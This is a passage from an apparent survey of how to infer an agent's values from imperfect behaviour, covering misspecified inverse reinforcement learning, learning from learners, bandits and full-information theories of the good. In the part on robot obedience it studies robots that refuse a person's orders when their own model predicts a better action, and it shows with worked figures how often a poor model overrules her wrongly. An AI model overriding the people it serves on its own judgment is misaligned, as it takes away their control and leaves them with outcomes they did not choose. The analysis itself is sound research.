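The rule does even worse with agents whose mistakes leave them below chance. In the two-exit example, an agent that takes blue five times when orange is worth more never beats someone who chooses exits by tossing a coin. An observer using the rule would conclude, like Carol, that orange is worth less. The result also depends on which random agents the observer compares the agent with. If they wander through the maze one random step at a time, they will hardly ever reach the distant orange exit. The agent then beats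 almost the same share of them whatever orange is worth, and the observer ends up nearly as undecided as Dan.

Kosoy's later version tries to handle systematic mistakes by attributing to the agent false beliefs about things it hasn't had time to work out. In her example, a patient usually takes homeopathic pills but takes conventional medicine when he has time to think through the results of a trial. The method gives more weight to the choices he makes after thinking, so it infers that he wants whichever pill works. This is close to asking what he would choose if he were better informed. Kosoy acknowledged the worry that an observer who fits values and false beliefs together could overfit, and said she had no complete argument that the model suits humans.

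Critics also doubted that there is a single utility function to find. One pointed out that people's preferences sometimes form loops. Kosoy compared such people to a chess program that uses quick rules of thumb when short of time and searches carefully otherwise. Its moves may be inconsistent, but its goal is still to win. The comparison works because the aim of chess is known. Another critic objected that an observer who infers the wrong values gets no feedback revealing the mistake.

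Christiano asked what the method would conclude about a committee, where the right answer seems to be a fair compromise between the members. Kosoy showed that if the members cooperate so well that nobody could gain without someone else losing, the committee acts as if it maximises a weighted average of their utilities, which the method could recover in a sufficiently complex setting. Christiano replied that almost no real committee is that efficient, and that assuming it is avoids the difficulty. For example, a committee that fails for a year to agree on a site for a library may be more effective at producing records of its meetings than at achieving anything its members want. Christiano thinks a single person may also be a set of interacting processes with different preferences that have never reached a settlement.

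## What does a wrong model of the agent's limits cost?

Each of these methods needs a model of how the agent decides. Nobody has a perfect model of a person, so the model will always be somewhat wrong, or misspecified. We can judge the harm by how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, or by how badly an assistant would serve the agent by acting on the inferred one.

Suppose an apple is worth 1 to Ann and a coconut −0.1. One observer infers 100 and −10. The apple figure is off by 99, but an assistant that used these values would always choose correctly for Ann, because both are her true values multiplied by 100. A second observer infers 1 and 0.1. The coconut figure is off by only 0.2, and an assistant that used these values to choose one piece of fruit for Ann would still pick the apple. But if it had to choose between one apple and a crate of 1,000 coconuts, it would value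 the crate at 100 and choose it, leaving Ann with −100 when she could have had 1.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure only the first kind of error. They argue that nobody can put a limit on the second kind without knowing where the assistant will act, because some environments greatly amplify small errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead fix the environment and use a distance between reward functions that reflects the possible damage. Potential-based shaping doesn't change how a reward function ranks policies, and neither does moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. From the versions of a reward function that differ only in these ways, Skalse and Abate take the one with the smallest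 sum of squares and scale it to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their scaled versions.

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The reward function the first observer infers is at distance 0 from the true one in both of Ann's choices. The second observer's is at distance 0 for the single coconut and 1 for the crate. If an assistant switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high, the true value lost is at most a constant times this distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. A similar lower bound applies to the worst such switch, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

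### When the wrong planner does no harm

Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the planner the agent really has. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function that would make f produce it. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold for all the reward functions under consideration:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
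2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward function.

The first condition limits the error when the model is wrong. The second limits it when the model is right, and so excludes planners that happen to avoid each other's blind spots. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under her model, and the fourth only ensures that the model is misspecified in some way.

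Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had required the two reward functions to be equivalent instead of at most ε apart. They considered two kinds of equivalence: having the same optimal policies, and ranking all policies in the same order. For each assumed planner, the table shows which errors still give an equivalent reward function. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping its actions varied.

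| Assumed planner | Optimal policies still correct | Whole ranking still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No errors tolerated | No errors tolerated |
| Noisily rational | Any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

An observer who assumes optimality treats whatever the agent does as best, so any departure from optimal behaviour gives her the wrong set of best actions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can still identify the best action when the agent makes mistakes. If Ann takes apples 60 per cent of the time, bananas 25 and cherries 15, the observer infers that apples are best. This is correct as long as Ann takes her favourite most often, even if the noisily rational formula describes her mistakes badly. The inference fails for an agent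 that usually takes the blue exit because it can't see the better orange one.

Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is tolerable assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. Ghosal and colleagues, who found regret when β was too high, gave the observer only a few pieces of feedback, so the two results need not conflict.

For the noisily rational and maximum-causal-entropy models, the 2024 paper also shows that an error keeps the distance within ε exactly when the agent behaves as the assumed planner would with some reward function at most ε from the true one. This condition is hard to check because it requires knowing the agent's real planner, so Skalse and Abate also examine particular kinds of error.

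An observer can infer the wrong values even when the agent's planner always produces nearly the same policy as the assumed one. Suppose an apple is worth 100.01 to Ann and a banana 100. At β = 1 she takes the apple 50.25 per cent of the time, and if the values were swapped, she would take it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose model is off by half a percentage point could therefore get her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any planner whose policy changes continuously with the rewards, however small the mismatch in behaviour. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the reversal counts as a total error under the distance measure, but Ann loses only 0.01 each time she gets the wrong fruit.

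### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a discount factor close to the right one is not guaranteed to give similar optimal policies, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the inferred reward function may be at least 0.5 from the true one, which is no better than an unrelated reward function. This applies to all three standard planners in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

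Suppose Ann can walk straight to work, which is worth 0 to her, or go by way of a café. Reaching the café is worth 0.5, walking from there to work is worth 0, and her discount factor is 0.9. An observer assumes it is 0.89. From Ann's choices, the observer can tell that the café route is worth 0.5 more to her than the direct one. A reward of 0.5 for reaching the café would explain this, but so would a reward of 89.5 for reaching it and −100 for walking from there to work, because 89.5 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.5. At Ann's real discount factor, the second explanation makes the café route worth 89.5 − 0.9 × 100 = −0.5, which is less than the direct route.

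A slightly wrong transition model has the same effect. Suppose a lever opens a left door 51 per cent of the time and a right door otherwise, but the observer thinks the odds are even. If pulling the lever is worth 1 to a mouse, the observer might infer a reward of −98 behind the left door and 100 behind the right. These rewards average 1 at even odds but −0.98 at the true odds, which would make pulling the lever worse than doing nothing.

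However, an assistant that kept the observer's mistake would still choose Ann's route correctly. At a discount factor of 0.89, both explanations make the café route worth 0.5. The same is true of any noisily rational agent while its environment stays the same, because the errors in the rewards and the discount factor cancel. They stop cancelling when someone corrects the discount factor without inferring the rewards again, or uses the rewards in a new environment. If Ann could work at the café, the assistant might estimate that staying there was worth 89.5 to her.

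An observer could also reject a reward of −100 for leaving a café because it seems implausible. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst errors, but the observer would have to be sure she hadn't excluded the true one.

### Worst cases and typical ones

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about typical errors. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers θ, and they measure the error in the observer's model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of

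log [true probability of the action / probability under the observer's model]

It is zero when the two agree.

Hong and colleagues' first result is still pessimistic. When actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the observer's model of a person can lead him to infer a θ very far from hers. Suppose someone turns a dial between 0 and 1, and θ sets which end she prefers. She prefers the low end, but has a bias toward a tiny range around 1. If the observer, unaware of this bias, sees her choose 1 once, he will infer that she prefers the high end. His model is still close to her overall behaviour because the range is so narrow that she rarely lands in it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since her bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happens to record.

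Their second result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. This is because the person's randomness limits how well any model can predict her. Under the observer's slightly wrong model, the true θ falls short of that limit by exactly the divergence, so the best-fitting θ can improve on the true one by at most that amount. Since the fit worsens steadily away from the best-fitting θ, the true θ must be close to it.

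The assumption is reasonable for a choice between chocolate and vanilla, where raising the value of chocolate never makes someone switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also describe a small maze where going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

They also derive upper bounds on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3, whereas a model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

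The two groups disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the observer knows. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. An observer who already knew that Ann cared only about reaching the café would infer a value of 0.5 with either discount factor. A small error in the model does much more harm when the observer has to consider every possible reward function.

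Hong and colleagues tested typical errors in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander. Each maze had a distant goal worth 3 and a safer, nearer stopping place worth 1, and the agents were either short-sighted or too confident that their moves would succeed. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence. For Lunar Lander, they trained a program to imitate the pooled play of ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to use this program's play to infer where the landing pad was. She modelled the player as a mixture of the program and a near-optimal player, and her error shrank as the program's share grew.

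This is encouraging, but every step moved the observer's model straight towards the right answer. Someone trying to improve a model of human behaviour usually can't tell whether a new detail brings it closer to the truth.

### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that a biased agent can even reveal more about its values than a perfect one. Suppose everyone knows that a distant orange exit is worth 10, but the observer doesn't know whether the nearby blue exit is worth 4 or nothing. A perfect agent goes to orange either way, so the observer learns nothing about blue from its route. An agent that can't see as far as orange will head for blue if it is worth 4 and wander if it isn't. An observer who knows about this limit can therefore learn blue's value from one journey, though she learns nothing about orange.

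Noise can also help, because an observer who knows β can use an agent's error rate to infer how strongly it prefers one option to another.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver changing lanes who had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function was, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward function put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged. This difference gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

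In 20 small random environments, where the observer saw 30 steps of behaviour, every bias tested except one modelled on loss aversion revealed more about the agent's values, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Many other strengths made inference harder, so this doesn't mean that biases usually help. The observer also knew exactly which bias the agent had and how strong it was.

An observer who instead assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept her prior. Carol had the same problem with the two exits. If orange was worth more, she would have done better to stay at even odds. But Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of the bias was often enough to beat the noisily rational model. An observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted did better even when she misjudged how short-sighted it was, or thought that it discounted later rewards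 heavily when it actually looked only a few steps ahead.

### Options the person didn't have

The observer can also be wrong about what the agent was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper bag with more in it. Suppose that, before the purchase, the observer thinks the bright bag is equally likely to be worth 2 more or 2 less to her than the cheap one. If she had compared them with β = 1, her purchase would give odds of 7.4 to 1 that she prefers the bright bag. But she noticed only one bag, so the odds should stay even.

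An error of this kind doesn't always change how well an assistant does on average. Suppose the shopper would have bought the same bag from the options she really had as from those the observer imagines, and the two sets are equally likely to be the real one. If mistaking one set for the other makes the assistant do worse, the opposite mistake is equally likely and makes it do better by the same amount.

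The worst errors happen when the person has options the observer doesn't know about, the observer assumes options the person doesn't have, and the best option is one of those assumed. Suppose Ann hates mud and can choose between a muddy path and a flooded one. She takes the muddy path. The observer doesn't know about the flooded path and thinks Ann could have taken a dry path or a slightly damp one. He thinks she chose the muddiest of three paths, so he concludes that she likes mud. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, errors like this could cause ten times as much regret as the worst cases of related kinds, although the median regret was zero for every kind.

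In another test, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at a marked goal, and had to cross lava to get there. The observer assumed she could also have stopped somewhere safe without reaching the goal. This added only one route that she had never considered, but the observer's inferences were very poor.

An observer can't count on noticing such mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans point out that machine learning predicts what an observer can see well, but offers much less assurance about what she can't see, such as someone's preferences. They also warn about having only short-term data on each person. For example, an observer who watches Ann study every evening for a month may conclude that she enjoys it, when she only wants to pass an exam in the spring. The observer would predict Ann's evenings well until the exam.

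### When to follow orders instead

An assistant whose model might be wrong could simply do what it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares a robot that always obeys with robots that estimate a person's preferences from her orders and refuse an order when they expect another action to serve her better. A robot with a perfect model can always do better than blind obedience. But when a driver takes over because her self-driving car is going too fast in the snow, the car should let her.

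If a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often but still serves the person better than a blindly obedient robot would. The paper therefore recommends including too many features rather than too few.

It also suggests a way to detect missing features. A robot that adopts whichever reward function best fits the orders so far should almost always obey the first order, because it has no other orders to fit. Suppose a kitchen robot considers only taste and price, and Ann's first order is for a breakfast that isn't the best option under any weighting of the two. The robot would refuse, which is a sign that Ann cares about something missing from its model, such as an allergy. The robot should then defer to her more.

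How much the robot should defer to Ann depends on how reliable its model actually is. Suppose Ann orders the better of two options 80 per cent of the time, the robot believes its model identifies the better one 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the robot calculates the probability that its own choice is better as (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69 per cent, and overrules her. But if the model is right only 60 per cent of the time, the robot's choice is better in only about 27 per cent of the cases where it overrules her.

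## How do inferred values change as an agent becomes more capable?

A model of an agent's limits can go out of date. A mouse learns its maze, and a beginner at chess starts to look more moves ahead. Their behaviour changes even if what they want stays the same, so an observer who keeps using the old model may mistake their improved skill for a change in preferences.

### Looking further ahead

Suppose a maze has a blue exit two steps away worth 4, an orange exit six steps away worth 10, and a green exit ten steps away worth 12. Walking carries no penalty, and the agent always goes to the best exit it can see. Only its search depth, the number of steps it looks ahead, varies.

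| Search depth | Exits it can see | Exit it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Blue | Blue |
| 6 to 9 | Blue, orange | Orange |
| 10 or more | Blue, orange, green | Green |

An observer who assumes the agent plans perfectly will conclude that its favourite exit changed at planning depth 6 and again at depth 10, although its reward function never changed. If she instead assumes noisy rationality and pools ten journeys from each of depths 2, 6 and 10, she will find that the agent took each exit ten times and conclude that it values all three equally.

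An observer who knows the depth does much better. When the agent takes orange at depth 6, she learns that it prefers orange to blue, and when it takes green at depth 10, she learns that it prefers green to both, which completes the ranking. If she had observed the agent only at depth 10, she would know its favourite but not how it ranks the other two.

Each change in this maze was an improvement, because looking further only revealed more exits and the agent switched only to better ones. Improvement is less steady when looking further reveals new consequences of an option the agent already knew about. Suppose option A gives a reward of 2 immediately, while option B gives 8 at step three and −10 at step four.

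| Search depth | Value of A as far as the agent sees | Value of B as far as the agent sees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| 4 or more | 2 | −2 | A |

At depths 1 and 2 the agent makes the right choice, but only because it sees too little of B to find it attractive. At depth 3 it is more capable but makes the wrong choice. Someone who observed only depths 1 to 3 might expect an even more capable agent to want B too, and researchers could make the same mistake when comparing the measured preferences of weaker and stronger language models. The agent's choice could also reverse again after depth 4. If B also yielded 20 at step nine, the agent would switch back to B at depth 9, and B would then be the right choice.

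People seem to look further ahead with practice. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. They fitted a model that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, searches the most promising moves first and sometimes overlooks a feature. Their data included an experiment in which 30 people played over five sessions, and more than ten million games from about 1.2 million users of a mobile app. In both, more experienced players planned further ahead.

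The model also predicted how long players took to move and where they looked, so the evidence is stronger than for the chess players whose inferred budgets rose with their rating. But experienced players also overlooked fewer features, so an observer who attributed all of their improvement to depth would misjudge why they used to make mistakes. The experiment couldn't show how greater depth affects inferred values, because everyone knew that the aim was to win.

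### When greater capability reveals the true ranking

If the agent discounts later rewards, there is a limit to how long its choices can keep reversing. Suppose no single reward is larger than r in either direction. Everything after the first h steps can then change the value of an action by at most

γʰ r / (1 − γ)

and the difference between two actions by at most twice that. With γ = 0.9 and r = 10, the agent's comparison is off by at most 200 × 0.9ʰ. If one action is truly better by 4, the agent is certain to rank the two correctly at every depth from 38 upwards. At smaller depths it may or may not.

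Planning further ahead makes the apparent ranking match the true one only if the agent also notices its options, knows what its actions do and resists temptation, and if its reward function stays the same while it improves. Removing one limitation can even make another more harmful. If an agent wrongly believes that fifteen steps away there is an exit worth 20, the belief does no harm until the agent can plan fifteen steps ahead. It will then walk past the green exit and reach a dead end.

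Even when all these conditions hold, a very capable agent may reveal only its favourite option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves this for "no-regret" learners, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. When each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the learner faces the same options every time, an observer who assumes that the learner's most recent choice is its favourite will lose at most 1 more in total than the learner does. But she can't reliably learn anything else about its preferences. For example, a learner that takes an apple every day has no regret whether it likes only apples or likes all fruit equally.

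The observer can learn more if the agent keeps making mistakes. Suppose Ann chooses noisily with β = 1, and her estimates of how much she will enjoy each fruit become accurate over time. In 1,000 days she takes 665 apples, 245 bananas and 90 cherries. The logarithms of 665/245 and 245/90 are both about 1, so an apple is worth about 1 more to her than a banana, and a banana about 1 more than a cherry. Her choices while she was still learning what she liked distort these figures, but they matter less as the record grows.

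### Learning from someone else's progress

An observer who watches an agent learn can infer its values before it has finished learning. Someone who doesn't know the rules of a board game could work out its aim by watching a beginner improve, and might then play better than the beginner does. This relies on the assumption that practice makes people better at getting what they want. The same assumption ruled out the explanation that the child wants crickets but gets steadily worse at choosing them.

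Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, show how to calculate a reward function from two successive policies. They assume that the learner gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with weight α. It works out the value Q(s, a) of taking each action and then carrying on with its old policy, π₁. Its new policy is

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Taking logarithms gives

α log π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) + f(s)

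where f(s) is the same for every action in a state. Adding f(s) to all the values in a state has the same effect as potential-based shaping of the rewards. The observer can therefore treat α log π₂ as the value of each action under a shaped version of the true reward function, r̄. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including the bonus, so

α log π₂(a | s) = r̄(s, a) + γ E[α log π₂(a′ | s′) − α log π₁(a′ | s′)]

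The average runs over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the old policy would take there. Moving it to the other side gives

r̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(s′)]

where KL(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one in state s′. The first term reflects what the learner now does. The second corrects for the fact that it judged each action by how it *used* to behave afterwards.

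Suppose a mouse can go through a right-hand door for a reward of 1, or enter a room on the left where it can press a lever for a reward of 2 or leave it alone for nothing. With α = 1 and no discounting, a mouse that starts by choosing at random will, after one improvement, go left two times in three and press the lever 88 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes this is its final behaviour will calculate that pressing the lever is worth log(0.667 × 0.881 / 0.333), or 0.57, more than the right-hand door. The true difference is 1. The mouse went left too rarely because it valued the room as if it would press the lever only half the time. The divergence in the room is 0.43, and adding this to 0.57 gives the true difference.

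Jacq and colleagues inferred a reward function from two policies of a learner in a small grid. The first policy moved at random and scored −19.7, and the second, after one improvement, scored 0.72. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the best possible score. Jacq and colleagues then inferred rewards from samples of behaviour alone, using four kinds of learner. For three of these, the new agent's average score was higher than the learner's best. For the fourth, which used a standard method called Q-learning, the new agent averaged 3.65, slightly below the learner's best of 3.99.

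The method also worked on three of four simulated robots, where the new agents improved 40 to 54 per cent more than the learner had while the observer watched. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the new agent did much worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect this happened because the hopper often fell over early in training, and the observer inferred that lying on the ground was a goal. If so, the observer mistook a frequent failure for a preference, the error that learning from progress was supposed to avoid.

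### Progress that isn't steady

People often get worse for a while as they learn. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore drop the assumption that each policy is better than the last. They assume only that the learner adjusts its behaviour in the direction that looks best from where it is, which can still make things worse if it goes too far. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each adjustment follows

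θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜ Gₜ ω

Here θₜ lists the settings that control the learner's behaviour at stage t, αₜ is its learning rate (how far the settings move at each adjustment), and ω lists the weights on the features. Gₜ records how much a small increase in each setting would change each feature's expected total. The observer chooses the ω that minimises the squared differences between the two sides of the equation.

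Suppose a driver on a new circuit can adjust her speed and the smoothness of her steering. An extra unit of speed adds 2 to her progress and takes 1 from her comfort, while an extra unit of smoothness adds 1 to comfort and leaves progress unchanged. After one lap she raises her speed by 0.3 and her smoothness by 0.1. If her learning rate is 0.1, her weights on progress and comfort must satisfy 2 × progress − comfort = 3 and comfort = 1, so they are 2 and 1. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can tell only that progress matters twice as much to her as comfort.

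Once the driver has found the best way round, she stops adjusting, so the observer can't use this method on further laps to learn more about how she weighs the two. The observer can also use her early laps to see what she tries to avoid, because, as Ramponi and colleagues point out, a learner gets into dangerous situations that an expert never enters.

In Ramponi and colleagues' grid tests, their method recovered the weights of all four kinds of learner, including some that didn't follow the assumed rule. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the learner that did follow it. Ramponi and colleagues also found a good reward function for the hopper, but they gave the observer two hand-picked features, distance moved and effort. This made her unlikely to conclude that the hopper valued lying down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses only recorded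 behaviour, but assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small.

All these methods assume that the learner is adjusting towards what it really wants. But the agent that switched from A to B when it reached depth 3 was adjusting towards the total it could see. An observer who assumed the change was an improvement would conclude that the agent prefers B, while one who knew its depth would not.

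### When someone stops trying an option

When a learner gives up on an option, the timing can show how bad that option is. Economists and computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly picks from a set of options, called arms, without knowing the average reward of each. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) defines the inverse bandit problem, in which an observer sees only the picks and must infer the average rewards.

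Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, consider a learner that tries all the options in turn and drops one when it is clearly worse than the best. After n tries of each, the learner allows for an error in each average of

C = √(2 log T / n)

where T is the total number of picks it will make. It drops an option when that option's average is 2C below the best. So the observer can estimate how much worse the option is by calculating 2C at that moment, without ever seeing a payoff.

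Suppose a laboratory plans 10,000 tests of ways to charge a battery, each scored from 0 to 1. If it drops one method after testing it 100 times, its rule for dropping methods implies that this method is about 0.86 worse than the best. If it drops another after 400 tests, that one is about 0.43 worse. An observer who knows the form of the rule but not its constants can still tell that the first method falls short of the best by twice as much as the second.

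But a learner that spends less time on poor options also reveals less about them. Guo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected error in an option's estimated payoff is at least 1/(16√n), where n is now the expected number of times the learner tries it. Estimating the payoffs also requires the learner's rule to respond to how bad the options are. If the laboratory always tested methods at random for a fixed period and then settled on the best, the timing would carry no information about the other methods.

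The observer may also recover what the learner believes rather than what is true. For example, someone who had one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to infer only the learner's current estimates. They study learners that choose each option with roughly the probability they assign to its being the best. They assume that the observer can estimate these probabilities and work out how uncertain the learner is.

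If a learner has two options, with an equal uncertainty of 1 about each, and picks the first 70 per cent of the time, it believes that option is better by 1.05. At 70.9 per cent the difference is 1.10, so a small error in the observed probability hardly matters. But the same error at 99 per cent raises the difference from 4.65 to 6.18. Once the learner picks one option almost every time, the observer can't tell a strong preference from an overwhelming one. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

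### Making behaviour worse on purpose

An observer who has no record of the agent learning can create a substitute using D-REX, a method described in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). She trains a program to copy the agent, then makes the copy take more and more random actions. She assumes that the copy does worse as its actions become more random, so she can rank its behaviour without asking anyone to judge it. She then looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to the less random behaviour.

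A new agent trained on the inferred reward function can outperform the original. For example, if random steering takes a car closer to the edge of the road, the inferred reward will rise with distance from the edge. The new agent may then stay further from the edge than the original driver did.

The method works well for slips but not for mistakes that the agent makes every time. In the earlier example with two exits, the short-sighted agent always takes blue, worth 4, and never orange, worth 10. Suppose a noisy copy picks one of the two at random in a share n of its journeys. Its average reward is

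4 × (1 − n) + 7 × n = 4 + 3n

which rises with the noise. The observer would rank the copies in exactly the wrong order and conclude that blue is better. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that noise may not always worsen performance in more complex settings. The exits show that even a very simple setting can break the assumption if the agent's usual behaviour is bad enough.

### Measuring capability without knowing the goal

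These methods would be easier to apply if the observer could measure capability separately. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is

−log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

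*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post on the same subject, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has exerted −log₂(2/8), or 2, bits of optimisation. If some outcomes are more likely than others without the agent, the observer can replace 2/8 with the probability that an outcome at least that good would have happened anyway.

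The measure requires a preference ranking. If the ranking of the eight outcomes is reversed, the same result is the seventh best and scores only 0.19 bits. As a commenter on the later post noted, it is circular to infer the ranking from the outcome and then use that ranking to measure the agent's power. An observer could always rank the actual outcome first and conclude that the agent is as powerful as it could be.

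Suppose the agent in the three-exit maze takes the orange exit one month and the green exit the next. If green was always its favourite, its power rose from log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits to log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. If its favourite changed from orange to green, its power was 1.58 bits in both months. Both explanations fit the two journeys equally well.

Yudkowsky proposes that the observer use some of her evidence to infer the agent's ranking and some to infer its power, then check whether the two together predict anything else. Without this check, she could explain a string of 30 coin tosses as the work of a mind that wanted exactly that string. Such a mind would have shown 30 bits of power, but describing what it wanted also takes 30 bits, so the explanation gains nothing. In the maze, the observer could have tested whether the agent had always preferred green by putting the green exit two steps away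 in the first month, since an agent with that preference would have taken it.

This is a good test for beliefs about limited foresight, but it doesn't rule out the negated twin, which makes all the same predictions.

Even with a known ranking, the measure may not match what people mean by capability. Another commenter observed that getting a taco takes far more work in a desert than in Berkeley, so the default probabilities have to account for the agent's circumstances. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* adds that someone has to decide when to rank the outcomes. In the example with A and B, an agent that chooses B looks successful at step three and unsuccessful at step four. A ranking also can't show whether an agent that gets the best or third-best outcome with equal probability does better than one that always gets the second-best.

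### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers define a person's good independently of her current capabilities. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

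Railton's version allows for the different needs of the informed and uninformed selves. Someone who knew everything about a city would have no use for a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

When the reward function is fixed, these accounts give the expected answers of green in the maze and A over B. The second example also shows why the information must be *full*, since the agent at depth 3 is better informed than the agent at depth 2 but chooses worse. An assistant that worked out what Ann would want if she knew only a little more might therefore serve her worse than one that took her present choices at face value.

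Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, someone who wants to help him should give him box B. Yudkowsky recognised that longer extrapolations are riskier, since they may lead to many different answers or to wishes that people today wouldn't recognise as their own.

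In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one person could be fully informed about all the lives she might lead. To compare them fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has vividly experienced life in a modern city can't also know what it is like to live in a religious community and never have known anything else. She could try the lives one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next. If she forgot each life before starting another, she would still have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and it isn't clear why her verdict then should be the right one. Sobel also suggests that a perfected self might see her ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and want it to end, even if the ordinary person was doing well.

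In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that becoming fully informed would change the person. How facts affect someone depends on her character and abilities, and nobody with the character and abilities people have now could take in all the facts. The fully informed version may be so different that the actual person has no reason to accept that version's judgement.

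Suppose Ann enjoys cheap sweet wine, takes a tasting course and comes out preferring dry wine. The course may have shown her what she would always have liked best, or it may have given her a new taste. Fred's case is easier because he wanted the diamond both before and after he learned where it was. Ann had no settled aim that dry wine served better, so it is harder to say that her first choice was a mistake. If the course changed her taste, someone who had followed her later preference and served her dry wine before the course would have given her something she didn't like.

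Ann's behaviour before and after the course can't show whether her values changed or she only got better at pursuing them. As long as both policies give every action some chance of being taken, Jacq and colleagues' formula will return a reward function that explains any change between them as an improvement, even if her tastes changed. Observing a third policy allows a partial check, because the rewards inferred from the two successive changes in policy should differ only by shaping. If they differ by more, either Ann's values changed or she doesn't learn in the way the observer assumed.

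## What do the choices of language models show?

The language models discussed here are programs trained on text and then trained further to act as assistants. Unlike with Ann, an observer can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering its earlier answers. She can also compare weak models with strong ones instead of waiting for one agent to improve. Researchers have used such comparisons to ask whether models have preference rankings, and whether greater capability makes the rankings clearer. A "preference" here means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

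### From pairs to a ranking

The observer offers the model two options at a time and records which one it picks. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each option x a number u(x), so that

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x) − u(y)]))

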